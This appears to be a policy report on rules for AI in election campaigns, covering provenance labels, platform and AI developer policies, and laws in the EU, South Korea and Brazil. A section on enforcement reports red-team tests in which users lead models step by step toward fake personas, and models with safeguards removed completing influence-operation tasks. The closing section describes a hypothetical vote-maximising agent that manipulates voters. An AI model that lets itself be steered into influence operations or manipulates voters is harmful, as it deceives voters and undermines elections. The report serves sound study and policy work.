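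A C2PA record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. A screenshot makes a new file without the record, many platforms strip it from uploads, and a television viewer has no file to inspect. Watermarks survive more copying, but cropping, compression and editing can weaken them, and a platform needs the right software to detect them. A campaign can also use an AI model that adds neither a C2PA record nor a watermark.

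Without these marks, investigators have to rely on detection software, which makes mistakes. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that short social media posts are especially hard to flag. Their detector needed at least 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and many of the messages that campaigns text to voters are shorter than that.

Provenance records also don't show whether a message is honest. Kamala Harris's campaign cut short a clip of JD Vance in a way that reversed his point. The clip could have carried a valid record of a genuine recording and a simple trim, without any sign that the trim changed his meaning. These records may be more useful for defending real footage. A politician would find it harder to dismiss a damaging video as a deepfake if the camera had signed it. AAPC recommends C2PA as a supplement to visible labels, which is sensible because few voters will inspect a file's history.

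### What voters are owed

Voters might be entitled to AI labels even if the labels changed no votes. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the Rapid Shave case, when it refused to let sellers decide which facts buyers ought to care about. If a voter wants to know whether a person wrote a message she received, a campaign should not withhold the answer because it thinks it irrelevant.

On this view, the result from Gallegos and colleagues is good news. Readers learned who wrote the message, considered the argument and were persuaded anyway, while the sponsor lost almost nothing by being open. A label is not supposed to make people reject good arguments, so it has not failed just because it changed few minds.

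The duty to inform voters does less to justify vague labels. People who distrusted the AAPC Foundation's conventional ad because of its notice were worse informed than if they had seen no notice. Voters need specific facts that bear on their judgment, for example that a voice is synthetic but the words are the candidate's own, that a machine is answering their texts, or that a confession never took place.

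For a faked confession, even a specific notice may not be enough. A sponsor who knows that many viewers will rely on the scene despite the warning cannot use the warning as an excuse. AAPC likewise tells its members not to distribute fabricated statements attributed to opponents, with or without a label.

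## What do platforms and AI developers allow campaigns to do?

The First Amendment limits governments, so private platforms can refuse to carry a faked confession, and AI developers can refuse to help make one, even if a state might have to tolerate it. Their rules vary widely. Google and Meta require sponsors to disclose realistic AI content in political ads, while TikTok takes no paid political ads. OpenAI bars campaigns from mass-producing messages with its models, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bars only deceptive ones.

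### What the platforms require

Google's *Political content*, which also governs ads on YouTube, and Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* both require political advertisers to verify their identity and disclose some AI content. X's *Political Content* requires campaign advertisers to get certified and prohibits false or misleading content, but does not mention AI. Snap, which owns Snapchat, reviews political ads case by case and prohibits any that deceive people or impersonate someone. TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections* (2025) bars candidates, parties and political action committees from advertising.

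The table covers paid ads in the United States. (Google, Meta and Snap no longer take political ads in the European Union.)

| Platform | Takes political ads? | AI content to declare | Resulting label | Exempt from declaring | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube | Yes, from verified advertisers | Realistic synthetic or altered images, video or audio of people or events | Google adds a notice to video ads and some mobile ads; advertisers add their own elsewhere | Edits that don't matter to the ad's claims | Account suspension, after at least seven days' warning |
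| Meta | Yes, from authorised advertisers | Realistic images, video or audio made or edited with "third-party generative AI tools" | "AI Info", behind a menu, when Meta's software detects AI | Anything unrealistic, or made without such tools | Rejection of the ad; possible penalties for repeat offenders |
| X | Yes, from certified advertisers | None in its political ad policy | None in that policy | Not applicable | Removal of advertisers, case by case |
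| Snapchat | Yes, after review | None in its political ad policy | "Paid for by" notice only | Not applicable | Rejection, or a request for changes |
| TikTok | No, except election authorities' information about voting | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | None stated in its ad policy |

Platforms would have treated Mike Collins's fake Ossoff video differently if he had paid to run it as an ad. On YouTube, he would have had to tick a disclosure box, and Google would have added a notice. On Meta, he would have had to declare the video if he had made it with another company's AI. X would have had to decide whether the video was misleading, and Snapchat could have refused it as an impersonation. TikTok would have rejected it regardless of its content, as it would any political ad.

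Google's rule on declaring AI content does not apply to every race. Google defines US election ads as those that feature federal or state candidates and officeholders, parties, or state ballot measures. An ad that only attacks a candidate for county commission seems to fall outside this definition, so the advertiser would not have to declare AI content.

The platforms also differ on targeting. Google lets election advertisers choose an audience only by location, age, gender and the content the ad appears beside. X also allows "custom audiences", which advertisers commonly build from their own lists of people. A campaign that knew which voters were worried about a parent's care could therefore try to reach them on X, but not through Google's election ads.

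### Which AI content counts

Google and Meta require advertisers to declare the use of AI only for realistic pictures and sound. Advertisers don't have to declare an AI-generated cartoon or a script that a language model wrote. The notice rules in Michigan and California are broader and come close to requiring a declaration for every use of AI.

Meta and Google treat realistic but harmless AI content differently. If a campaign replaces stock footage of a handshake with two AI-generated people, Meta's rule appears to require a declaration, because it covers any realistic-looking person who does not exist. Google exempts synthetic content that is "inconsequential to the claims made in the ad", which probably includes the handshake. This exemption is close to the materiality requirement in advertising law, and it spares honest campaigns a label that could reduce their support. But the advertiser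 first judges what is inconsequential, and has an obvious interest in avoiding the label.

Google's and Meta's disclosure rules cover more than state laws that protect only real people. The invented podcast hosts in the ad for Chris Carr impersonated nobody, so they were not deepfakes, but a sponsor who ran that ad on YouTube or Facebook would probably have to disclose them. Both companies' rules also seem to cover a candidate who uses AI to read her script in a copy of her voice, since she never spoke the words.

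The American Association of Political Consultants is more lenient than either company about cloning a candidate's voice but stricter about attack ads, since it rejects ads that fake an opponent's statements even if they are labeled. Its advice applies only to its members, and a campaign can now make a deepfake without hiring a consultant.

According to the change log on its policy, Meta once required advertisers to declare realistic media that anyone had "digitally created or altered" to show something that did not happen. When Meta announced that it would start detecting AI content automatically on 1 June 2026, it narrowed the requirement to media made or edited with third-party generative AI. Under the new wording, an advertiser who fakes a confession with a lookalike and ordinary editing software does not have to declare it.

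The new wording also leaves out Meta's own AI tools. This would matter less if Meta always labelled their output. But the Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its content decisions, expressed concern at reports that only some of that output is properly labelled.

Even a correct label on Meta may do little. When Meta's software detects AI in an ad, it puts the words "AI Info" in a panel that viewers can open through a three-dot menu. Many people in the labelling experiments missed notices on their screens, so few voters are likely to find one behind a menu. Google's notice appears in the ad itself, so voters are much more likely to see it.

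### Ordinary posts

The rules on declaring AI content in ads do not apply to a video that a campaign posts to its own account, as Collins did. TikTok's ban also covers only paid promotion. Candidates cannot buy ads there or pay creators to promote them, but anyone can post political videos that follow its general rules for users.

X has changed its approach to ordinary posts several times. Its *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), published shortly before Twitter was renamed X, banned synthetic media that could deceive people and lead to harm, and allowed the platform to label or remove such posts. In January 2026 X introduced a "Manipulated media" label for misleading images, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026). Two months later it began requiring creators who share in its revenue to disclose AI videos of armed conflict,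 according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). A first offence costs them 90 days' income from the programme. The rule does not cover AI videos on other subjects, such as a fake confession by a senator.

Meta's experience shows that platforms can label too much as well as too little. According to PetaPixel, in 2024 Meta put "Made with AI" on photographs that people had only cropped or lightly edited, then adopted the vaguer "AI Info" after photographers complained. For video, the Oversight Board found that Meta labeled too little. Labels depended on users disclosing that they had used AI or on someone escalating the post to Meta's policy staff, and the board thought this was neither robust nor comprehensive enough for the amount of AI content and how fast it spreads.

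### OpenAI's ban on mass campaigning

Developers can act earlier than platforms because campaigns use a model to generate content before they post it. Developers' rules also apply directly to AI agents, which political ad policies barely cover.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already prohibited "political campaigning" in early October 2025 and kept the wording in an update later that month. The phrase could cover almost anything a campaign does. By June 2026, OpenAI had published a definition in *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which limits the ban to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to all users, including outside groups and private individuals.

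Under this definition, a campaign may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events, or draft a speech that the candidate will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign emails, texts or robocalls, to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters, donors or reporters. Individually tailored messages are banned even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. Consultants commonly use AI to write fundraising emails, so much routine campaign work would break OpenAI's rules if they did it with ChatGPT.

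OpenAI presents the ban as a way to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI", which suggests that it may not be permanent. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirmed in October that the ban still applied and that ChatGPT would carry no political ads. The company had also changed its image tools so that requests for pictures that depict election interference or might discourage voting produce images that look like cartoons rather than photographs. Unlike a label, this safeguard does not depend on users disclosing that they used AI or on viewers noticing the disclosure. It would not protect Ossoff from a fake confession, though, because that does not depict election interference.

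### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic began with a wider ban than OpenAI's and then relaxed it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade using Claude to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, that ruled out using it to write an essay in favour of a minimum wage.

In August 2025 Anthropic said users had found its ban on campaign content an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. It replaced the ban with narrower ones on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or involve "voter and campaign targeting". By April 2026 the company was counting requests for campaign content as legitimate in its tests.

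It then revised the policy again. The new version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. That was nine days after the midterms, so the 2025 rules appear to have applied throughout the campaign.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* forbids automated calls or messages to voters at scale "that conceal their artificial origin". It also bans messages that hide who sponsored them and content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic". It allows clearly disclosed parody. The section on democratic processes no longer mentions voter targeting, but elsewhere the policy prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour "by impairing decision-making".

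| What a campaign wants to do | OpenAI | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech for the candidate | Allowed | Not prohibited |
| Write thousands of accurate emails to voters | Prohibited | Not prohibited if the sponsor is clear |
| Decide which voter gets which message | Prohibited | Not mentioned in its election rules |
| Run an AI agent that texts voters | Prohibited | Prohibited if it hides that it is AI |
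| Make a deepfake of an opponent | Prohibited if deceptive, and probably even if labelled | Prohibited if undisclosed or misleading |

### Banning campaigning or banning deception

One advantage of OpenAI's approach is that its staff only need to check whether a customer is producing campaign messages in bulk, and rarely have to judge whether a political claim is true. The rule is the same for both parties. Unlike honesty rules, it also covers the danger of one campaign holding a million accurate but one-sided conversations.

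OpenAI's ban on campaigning also forbids many uses that wrong nobody. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York, used AI chatbots to organise volunteers when he was running against the party establishment. A chatbot that deals with a campaign's supporters breaks OpenAI's rules even if it only tells them when to turn up. A well-funded candidate can hire staff to do that work, so the ban probably hurts poorer campaigns more.

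Anthropic's approach is closer to what people object to, because it permits the accurate reminder and forbids the faked confession. But somebody has to decide what is deceptive, and the policy's ban on "false or misleading information" about candidates covers much more than forged speech. If Ossoff's staff had used Claude to draft his misleading ad about Collins and the Epstein files, Anthropic would have had grounds to suspend their account, even though the ad contained no deepfake. The policy is broader than the Minnesota ban on ballot-question lies that a federal appeals court struck down, but a company does not have to defend its rules against a First Amendment challenge.

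The difficulty is worse for an AI agent because it makes many claims to each voter. Telling an agent to rely on facts tends to make it produce more false claims, so a campaign that gave this instruction could break Anthropic's rule every day without anyone intending to deceive.

### What this means for firms like Convos

Convos's Wisconsin agent texted voters about a candidate and then answered their questions. If Convos had built it on an OpenAI model, both activities would have violated OpenAI's current rules, even if the agent told voters that they were talking to a virtual assistant.

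The notice would have mattered a great deal if the agent had run on Claude. Anthropic's current policy forbids fake personas that "convince people they are interacting with a human", so an agent could introduce itself as a virtual assistant but not as "Sarah from Milwaukee". Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI but does not require it. A firm using Claude would be safer requiring disclosure, because its own account would be at risk if a client left the notice out. Under the 2025 rules, which were in force at the time, even messages that disclosed the AI might have counted as voter targeting, because the group had picked out undecided voters.

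Federal law does not require AI agents to disclose that they are machines, but Anthropic's rule now makes this a contractual requirement, at least for its own customers.

### Models that anyone can run

A campaign can avoid all of this by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files for anyone to download and alter. The developer may attach conditions to the download, but it cannot see what a campaign does with the model on the campaign's own computers or cut off the campaign's access.

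In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training for persuasion made even a small open model nearly as persuasive as the commercial GPT-4.5. A campaign that uses an open model to avoid developers' rules may therefore give up little persuasive power. The rules may slow down campaigns that want the best or easiest tools, but they will not stop one that is determined to deceive.

A campaign that uses an open model still needs a phone company to carry its calls and texts, as Steve Kramer did for the fake Biden calls, or a platform to show its videos. As open models improve, the companies that deliver messages will have to do more of the enforcement.

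### How well companies enforce their rules

In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reports testing whether its models follow its election rules. It gave them 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 per cent of the time.

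Opus and Sonnet did less well when Anthropic simulated influence operations, in which a user leads the model step by step towards creating fake personas or fabricated content. Opus responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 90 per cent. Anthropic wrote and graded these tests itself. An operator who failed nine times in ten could keep trying unless the company noticed and closed the account.

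Another test measured whether models could plan and run an influence operation with no human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. With safeguards removed, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction in practice. Even so, the result implies that an equally capable open model without those safeguards could carry out much of such an operation.

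These tests also cannot show whether campaigns obey the rule against hiding an agent's artificial origin. A request for a hundred friendly texts about a candidate's care plan looks innocent, and nothing in it shows whether the campaign will sign them "Sarah", as if a person had written them. The company has to investigate the customer to find out. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they monitor for misuse and have teams that look into coordinated deception, and OpenAI has regularly published its findings since February 2024. Developers probably cannot rely on the models to enforce the rules, because hardly any model in the persuasion experiments declined to argue for a policy.

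Platforms depend heavily on sponsors to tell the truth. Google asks advertisers to declare fakes by ticking a box, and the sponsors most likely to leave it blank are those who want viewers to believe the fake. Google gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account, so a sponsor who released an undeclared deepfake in the last week of a campaign could not lose the account over it before the vote, though Google could still disapprove the ad. X's *Political content FAQs* sets no fixed penalty, and the company considers which rules an advertiser has broken, how often, and over what period. Snapchat relies more on human reviewers, who look for misleading uses of AI in political ads, according to Ramirez-Camara's *Snapchat announced updated transparency and safety policies*.

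It is hard for outsiders to tell how many sponsors ignore these rules. The Wesleyan Media Project counts ads with AI disclaimers, but its count includes television ads, which no platform's rule covers. It can even be hard to tell whether a particular ad has a label. KSL reported that the National Republican Senatorial Committee's ad with a synthetic James Talarico had no disclosure, while The American Prospect found a tiny one. The committee may have released two versions, or a reporter writing about AI disclosure may have missed the label, in which case most voters would have missed it too.

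### Should companies draw the line?

Private rules have advantages over laws. They apply in Georgia, which has no election deepfake law, and to outside groups that the federal ban on misrepresentation does not cover. Companies can also act quickly. Google reviews most ads within one business day, while Arizona's court procedure takes two days, and AI developers can train a model not to make fakes. Platforms may also reject a candidate's dishonest ad, which television stations would have to run.

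But voters and candidates didn't choose these rules and can't vote to change them. Snap reserves the right to reject political ads "in our sole discretion", and candidates have only its promise that it will never use it to favour one side. Favouritism is a greater worry at X, whose owner, Elon Musk, reposted the fake Kamala Harris video. If a platform wrongly rejects an ad in October, the candidate has little hope of getting a court to reverse the decision before the vote.

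Companies can also change their rules at any time. Meta narrowed its rule on declaring fakes in the middle of an election year. In under two and a half years, Anthropic went from banning all political advocacy to banning only deceptive uses. Each change may have been sensible, but a state legislature would have had to debate it in public. A campaign that planned its texting programme around one policy could also find a different one in force by election day. Companies could easily address part of this objection by freezing their election rules several months before a vote.

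Because companies' rules differ, a sponsor whom Snapchat turns away can try X, which weakens any single rule. But a campaign that one company has treated unfairly can also go to another, so private judgments are less dangerous than a government's. That protection is weaker where a few companies control most of the audience. The case for letting sponsors shop around is weakest for forged footage of candidates, and OpenAI has asked for a common rule on it. The company supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, the proposed federal ban, which would face the same First Amendment objections as the state laws.

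## How do other democracies draw the line?

Other democracies have stricter rules on AI campaigning than the United States, including some that American courts would almost certainly strike down. The European Union restricts campaigns' use of personal data and requires AI agents to identify themselves. South Korea bans realistic election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and Brazil bans them throughout the campaign. Both bans apply even to labeled deepfakes. There is some good evidence on how well companies and officials enforce these rules, but very little on whether the rules protect voters.

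### Europe's limits on personal data

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It regulates what sponsors must disclose and how they choose their audience. It does not regulate what ads say, so a campaign can lie in an ad without breaking it.

Every political ad in the EU must have a prominent label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and the election, and states whether the sponsor targeted it. A longer notice gives the amount spent and says whether the money came from outside the EU. If AI helped decide who would see an online ad, voters must be able to find that out.

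The limits on targeting are stricter than any disclosure rule. A campaign may use personal data to target online political ads only if whoever controls the data collected it directly from the voter, and the voter explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, nobody may profile voters using sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions. Parties can still write to their own members and subscribers, but they may not use personal data to choose which of them get which message.

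A campaign that bought data about a woman's worries over her father's care could not use it to target her with an online ad. The Wisconsin group's list of undecided voters would also be a problem, since being undecided is arguably a political opinion. It is less clear whether a text message counts as online advertising, though the regulation defines political advertising broadly enough to include messages that a party itself sends.

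These rules protect autonomy in roughly the sense Susser and colleagues meant, because a voter can find out that someone targeted her and why. But the rules also stop a campaign from using bought data to tell her about a care plan that would help her.

### What happened when Meta and Google left

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU. *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, by Google vice president Kroeber-Riel (2024), objects that the definition of a political ad is too broad to apply reliably and that there is no dependable data on local elections across 27 countries. Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU on 6 October 2025. Its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) objects mainly to the limits on targeting, which the company said would make ads less relevant.

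Google objects to legal uncertainty, which clearer guidance might reduce, while Meta objects largely to the purpose of the law. Meta could in principle have sold ads that used no personal data, but the law's limits also cover the software that decides which users see an ad, so Meta would have had to change how its advertising works.

Paid political messages continued to appear. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a report by the Berlin civil liberties group Liberties, covers the campaign for Hungary's April 2026 election. A pro-government movement placed 183 ads on Meta's services after the ban. Meta eventually classified 84 per cent of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences, and the movement could keep submitting new versions. A Facebook profile with a picture of a Russian businessman bought at least 34 ads within days of its creation.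 AI-generated attack videos had become routine, and Hungary had no working authority to enforce the EU regulation against sponsors.

The same thing happened in Cyprus, which voted in May. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes how Cypriot academics searched for ads naming any of the 753 candidates or their parties. They found at least 2,457 on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok, which has banned political ads since 2019. One candidate kept advertising on Meta after 19 violations. Meta had removed fewer than 1 per cent of the ads while they were running, but 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours of a meeting with the researchers. This suggests that Meta could have found many of the ads earlier.

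The researchers found only 15 banned ads on Google, all from one advertiser, and credited Google's identity checks. Those checks may well work better than Meta's, since Meta reviewed each ad without checking whether the buyer was a candidate. However, Liberties points out that Google's public archive does not keep ads that broke the ban, so a search could easily miss them.

According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz still think the platforms' withdrawal did more good than harm, even though deepfakes reportedly flooded online platforms during the campaign. An end to paid ads might also reduce the advantage of rich parties. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, found that parties with a larger share of ad spending also tend to win a larger share of votes, but attributed this mostly to big parties having more money rather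 than to the power of ads. Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* argues that bans favour people whose posts already spread widely without payment. New candidates with few followers would not have this advantage.

The EU is still building its public archive of political ads. A pilot version opened on 12 October 2026, but publishers do not have to use it yet, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). Because Meta and Google no longer sell political ads in the EU, the archive will have far fewer lawful ads to record.

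### Could a campaign's agent break the AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Under Article 5, a use is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

- an AI system deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
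- this causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken; and
- the result is significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

Suppose an AI agent poses as a volunteer called Sarah and frightens a voter with false claims about a candidate's plan for hospitals. That is probably deceptive enough for the first condition. The campaign might say it never told the agent to lie. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. On that reading, a regulator would not have to decide whether software can have intentions. The campaign's lawyers could still argue that the word "purposefully" requires intent.

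The second condition can also be met, because a voter who believes false claims about hospitals cannot make an informed choice about them. The third is harder to prove. In the American election experiment, the model arguing for Kamala Harris raised her share of the vote by only about two points, so most people who talked to it would have voted the same way without it. A regulator might have to rely on the campaign's own tests to show that the agent changed anyone's decision.

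The requirement of harm is the biggest obstacle to applying the Act to election campaigns. The Act's preamble emphasises serious effects on people's health or finances, and a voter who is tricked into choosing the other candidate usually suffers neither. The philosophers who worry about equality or the will of the public would say that the electorate as a whole has been harmed. The Act does recognise harm to groups, but counting an election result as that kind of harm would be a strained reading.

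A fundraising agent could meet the threshold of significant harm more easily. If it pressed a confused elderly supporter to give away her savings, the financial harm would be obvious. Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The case would be less clear for an agent that told people the wrong election date, because they would lose a legal right but not their health or money.

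The Act's list of "high-risk" systems also includes those meant to influence how people vote, if voters are exposed to their output. That describes an AI agent well, but excludes software that only helps staff plan a campaign. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. But legislators postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, according to *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

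### Europe's duty to disclose AI

The delay did not apply to most of Article 50, which deals with transparency. Those provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. Developers of systems that talk to people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Developers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, though systems already on the market had until 2 December. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL.

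The Act requires the notice by the time of the first interaction, so "Sarah from Milwaukee" would be illegal in the EU from the first text. The duty falls on the agent's developer, so a firm like Convos could not let its clients decide whether to give the notice.

The Act also gives satire more protection than California did. A satirical deepfake needs a notice, but the notice must not spoil the work, which answers part of Judge Mendez's objection that a label would "kill the joke". AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest also needs a notice, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign can therefore publish an AI-drafted policy page without a label if its staff have reviewed the page and the campaign takes editorial responsibility for it.

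Hungary and Cyprus both voted before these duties applied, so their elections are no guide to how well the duties work.

### South Korea's 90-day ban

Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act forbids anyone to make or share AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before an election if the material is hard to distinguish from reality, even if it is labeled as AI-generated. Before that period, such material is legal if it is labeled.

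Under South Korea's deepfake ban, officials don't have to decide whether a deepfake is false, harmful or meant to deceive, the questions that caused so much trouble for American states. Unlike California's law, the ban also covers flattering deepfakes. But it forbids far more speech that is honest. For example, a candidate who has lost her voice may not campaign with an openly labelled synthetic copy of it.

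South Korea's National Election Commission asked for the deletion of 388 deepfake videos in the 2024 general election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Before the local elections of 3 June 2026, the number had passed 10,300 by 28 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. Better AI tools probably explain much of the increase, but the commission may also have got better at finding deepfakes.

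Officials rarely go beyond deletion. Earlier in the 2026 campaign, when the commission had made 8,832 requests, *Deepfakes, real votes* counted two criminal complaints, one request for an investigation and 32 warnings, or about one formal action for every 250 requests. The commission filed the first police complaint under the deepfake rules on 9 February, against a candidate named Park, who withdrew two weeks later. It accused him of spreading false information, and the 90-day period had not yet begun, so the complaint did not test the ban on labelled or truthful material.

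These figures show how active the commission is, but not how many voters saw the posts before it acted or whether the ban deterred people from making more. The number of requests also raises a concern about free speech. If the commission made all its 2026 requests during the 90-day period, it averaged more than 100 a day, which left little time to judge whether a video was an obvious joke.

### Brazil's ban and its chatbot rules

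In Brazil, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the rules for campaigns and judges cases under them. It bans using deepfakes to help or hurt a candidate throughout the campaign, even if the person shown has agreed. Correio Braziliense (2026) reports that the definition covers the image or voice of anyone "living, dead or even fictitious". The invented podcast hosts who praised Chris Carr in Georgia could therefore count as deepfakes in Brazil, even though they impersonated nobody.

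Other AI-made material is legal if it is labeled. Campaigns must say explicitly and prominently that they fabricated or manipulated the content, and which technology they used (TSE, 2026). For 2026 the court added a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) describes the blackout as a ban on posting altered content on social media. It is aimed at last-minute fakes, which leave no time for a reply.

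Brazil also has the most specific rules on AI agents. A 2024 resolution lets a campaign use a chatbot or avatar to communicate with voters if it discloses the AI, but bars it from simulating a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. Subtext's product, which replies to voters "in the candidate's voice", would likely violate that ban. An undisclosed "Sarah", who is not a real person, would likely violate the disclosure requirement instead.

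In a TSE bulletin (2026), Justice Dias Toffoli said that using chatbots or robots to boost political content is "totally prohibited" even if the content is true, and that the party or candidate must do the promotion. Like OpenAI's ban on mass campaigning, this rule limits scale rather than dishonesty. It would probably have stopped Defend Our Courts, an outside group, from texting a million voters in Wisconsin.

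The biggest test of Brazil's deepfake ban came just before the October 2026 election. In July, the convention that chose Senator Flávio Bolsonaro as a presidential candidate featured an AI-generated version of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, urging people to support his son. The elder Bolsonaro was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. On 1 September, the electoral court voted 4–3 not to punish the senator (Savarese, 2026, *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*). The majority reasoned that the video was not a public political ad because it was for a private event before the senator's candidacy was official.

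The court also narrowed the ban. *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (Coura, 2026) reports that most of the judges held that a deepfake must be both realistic and plausible. That test probably protects cartoons, and might have protected Ken Paxton's ad, in which a realistic fake of James Talarico did something hard to believe. It also gives campaigns a reason to make their deepfakes slightly implausible.

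The decision could affect more than 50 other cases, including some about simulated endorsements and invented polls, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Campaigns learned what the ban meant only about a month before the vote. A court that can revise its own rules can respond quickly to new technology, but candidates may not know in advance what is legal. No systematic study of how the rules worked in October appears to have been published.

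### Comparing the costs

The table applies each system's AI rules to the same campaign messages. Other laws, such as defamation, might still apply.

| Message | European Union | South Korea, last 90 days | Brazil, during the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic deepfake of an opponent, labelled | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Candidate's own cloned voice, labelled | Allowed | Banned | Probably banned |
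| Obvious AI cartoon | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with a label, except during the blackout |
| AI agent that texts voters and says it is AI | Allowed, subject to limits on personal data | Outside the deepfake ban | Allowed, but not for mass promotion |
| AI agent that texts voters as "Sarah" | Banned | Outside the deepfake ban | Banned |

The EU's approach restricts the least speech. It mainly protects voters' autonomy by letting them know who is addressing them and limiting how campaigns can use their data. South Korea's ban protects voters from false impressions, but it also covers some content that would not mislead them. Brazil's rules also aim at fairness between candidates, which best explains its ban on automated promotion of true messages.

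American courts are hostile to restricting speech for the sake of fairness, but European judges are not. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the UK's ban on political advertising on television, partly because wealthy groups could otherwise distort public debate (*Online Political Microtargeting* (2025)).

The experiments on labels give some support to the bans in South Korea and Brazil. Many people relied on a faked confession despite a clear warning, so a fake that complies with Article 50 could still mislead European voters. This supports banning labelled fakes of an opponent's words, but not a candidate's labelled copy of her own voice. Both countries could allow candidates to copy their own voices with a label and still ban fakes of their opponents.

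## Where should the line fall when an AI agent does the campaigning?

Legislators could hold an AI agent to the standards of a human canvasser, give it duties that no canvasser has, or ban it from seeking votes. The best arguments support the middle option. An agent should say that it is a machine and who is paying for it, and its sponsor should be responsible for what it tells people. The case for a ban depends mostly on abilities that no agent has yet shown in a real campaign.

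### Five positions

Tom Carroll, whose firm Convos supplied the Wisconsin agent, told Javaid that he offers campaigns "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". If that comparison is right, an agent should meet the standards of a human canvasser. It may argue one side and pick the argument that suits the listener, but it may not lie. Carroll writes in Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms* that if AI answers a voter, "the campaign owns that answer" and must correct any mistake.

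Some people with no product to sell support this position. Bailey and Torres point out that cheap chatbots let poorly funded candidates offer the personal contact that used to take a large staff. In *AI and the Future of American Politics*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe campaigners' use of AI as an incremental step in decades of computerisation. That is a reason to apply familiar standards, though they also complain that nobody oversees any of it.

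Others would add disclosure rules. David Rand, who worked on the persuasion experiments, wants campaign finance law to make AI canvassers more transparent, according to 404 Media. He advises people to consider the motives of whoever instructed a model, which they can do only if they know that they are talking to a model and who is paying for it.

The best-known argument for limiting an agent's methods is a thought experiment in Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections*. Archon Fung, a political scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, imagine Clogger, a machine whose only goal is to get its client elected. It writes to each voter individually, learns by trial and error which messages change votes, and adjusts as people reply. No person chooses its tactics, and some might not look political, such as burying the other side's messages by sending that side's voters a stream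 of sports news. If the rival campaign bought a similar machine, the campaign with the better machine would win, and the result would reveal little about which policies voters wanted. Fung and Lessig suggest that election commissions could try to ban or severely regulate such systems. A milder rule would let agents campaign but forbid particular methods.

Josh Justice, the texting executive, thinks it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters at all. He accepts AI for analysing data or guiding volunteers, so he objects to AI taking the volunteer's place. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch suggest why this might matter. A voter can take a volunteer's call as a sign of real conviction and hold the volunteer to account for what she says, but an AI agent has no convictions and cannot be embarrassed.

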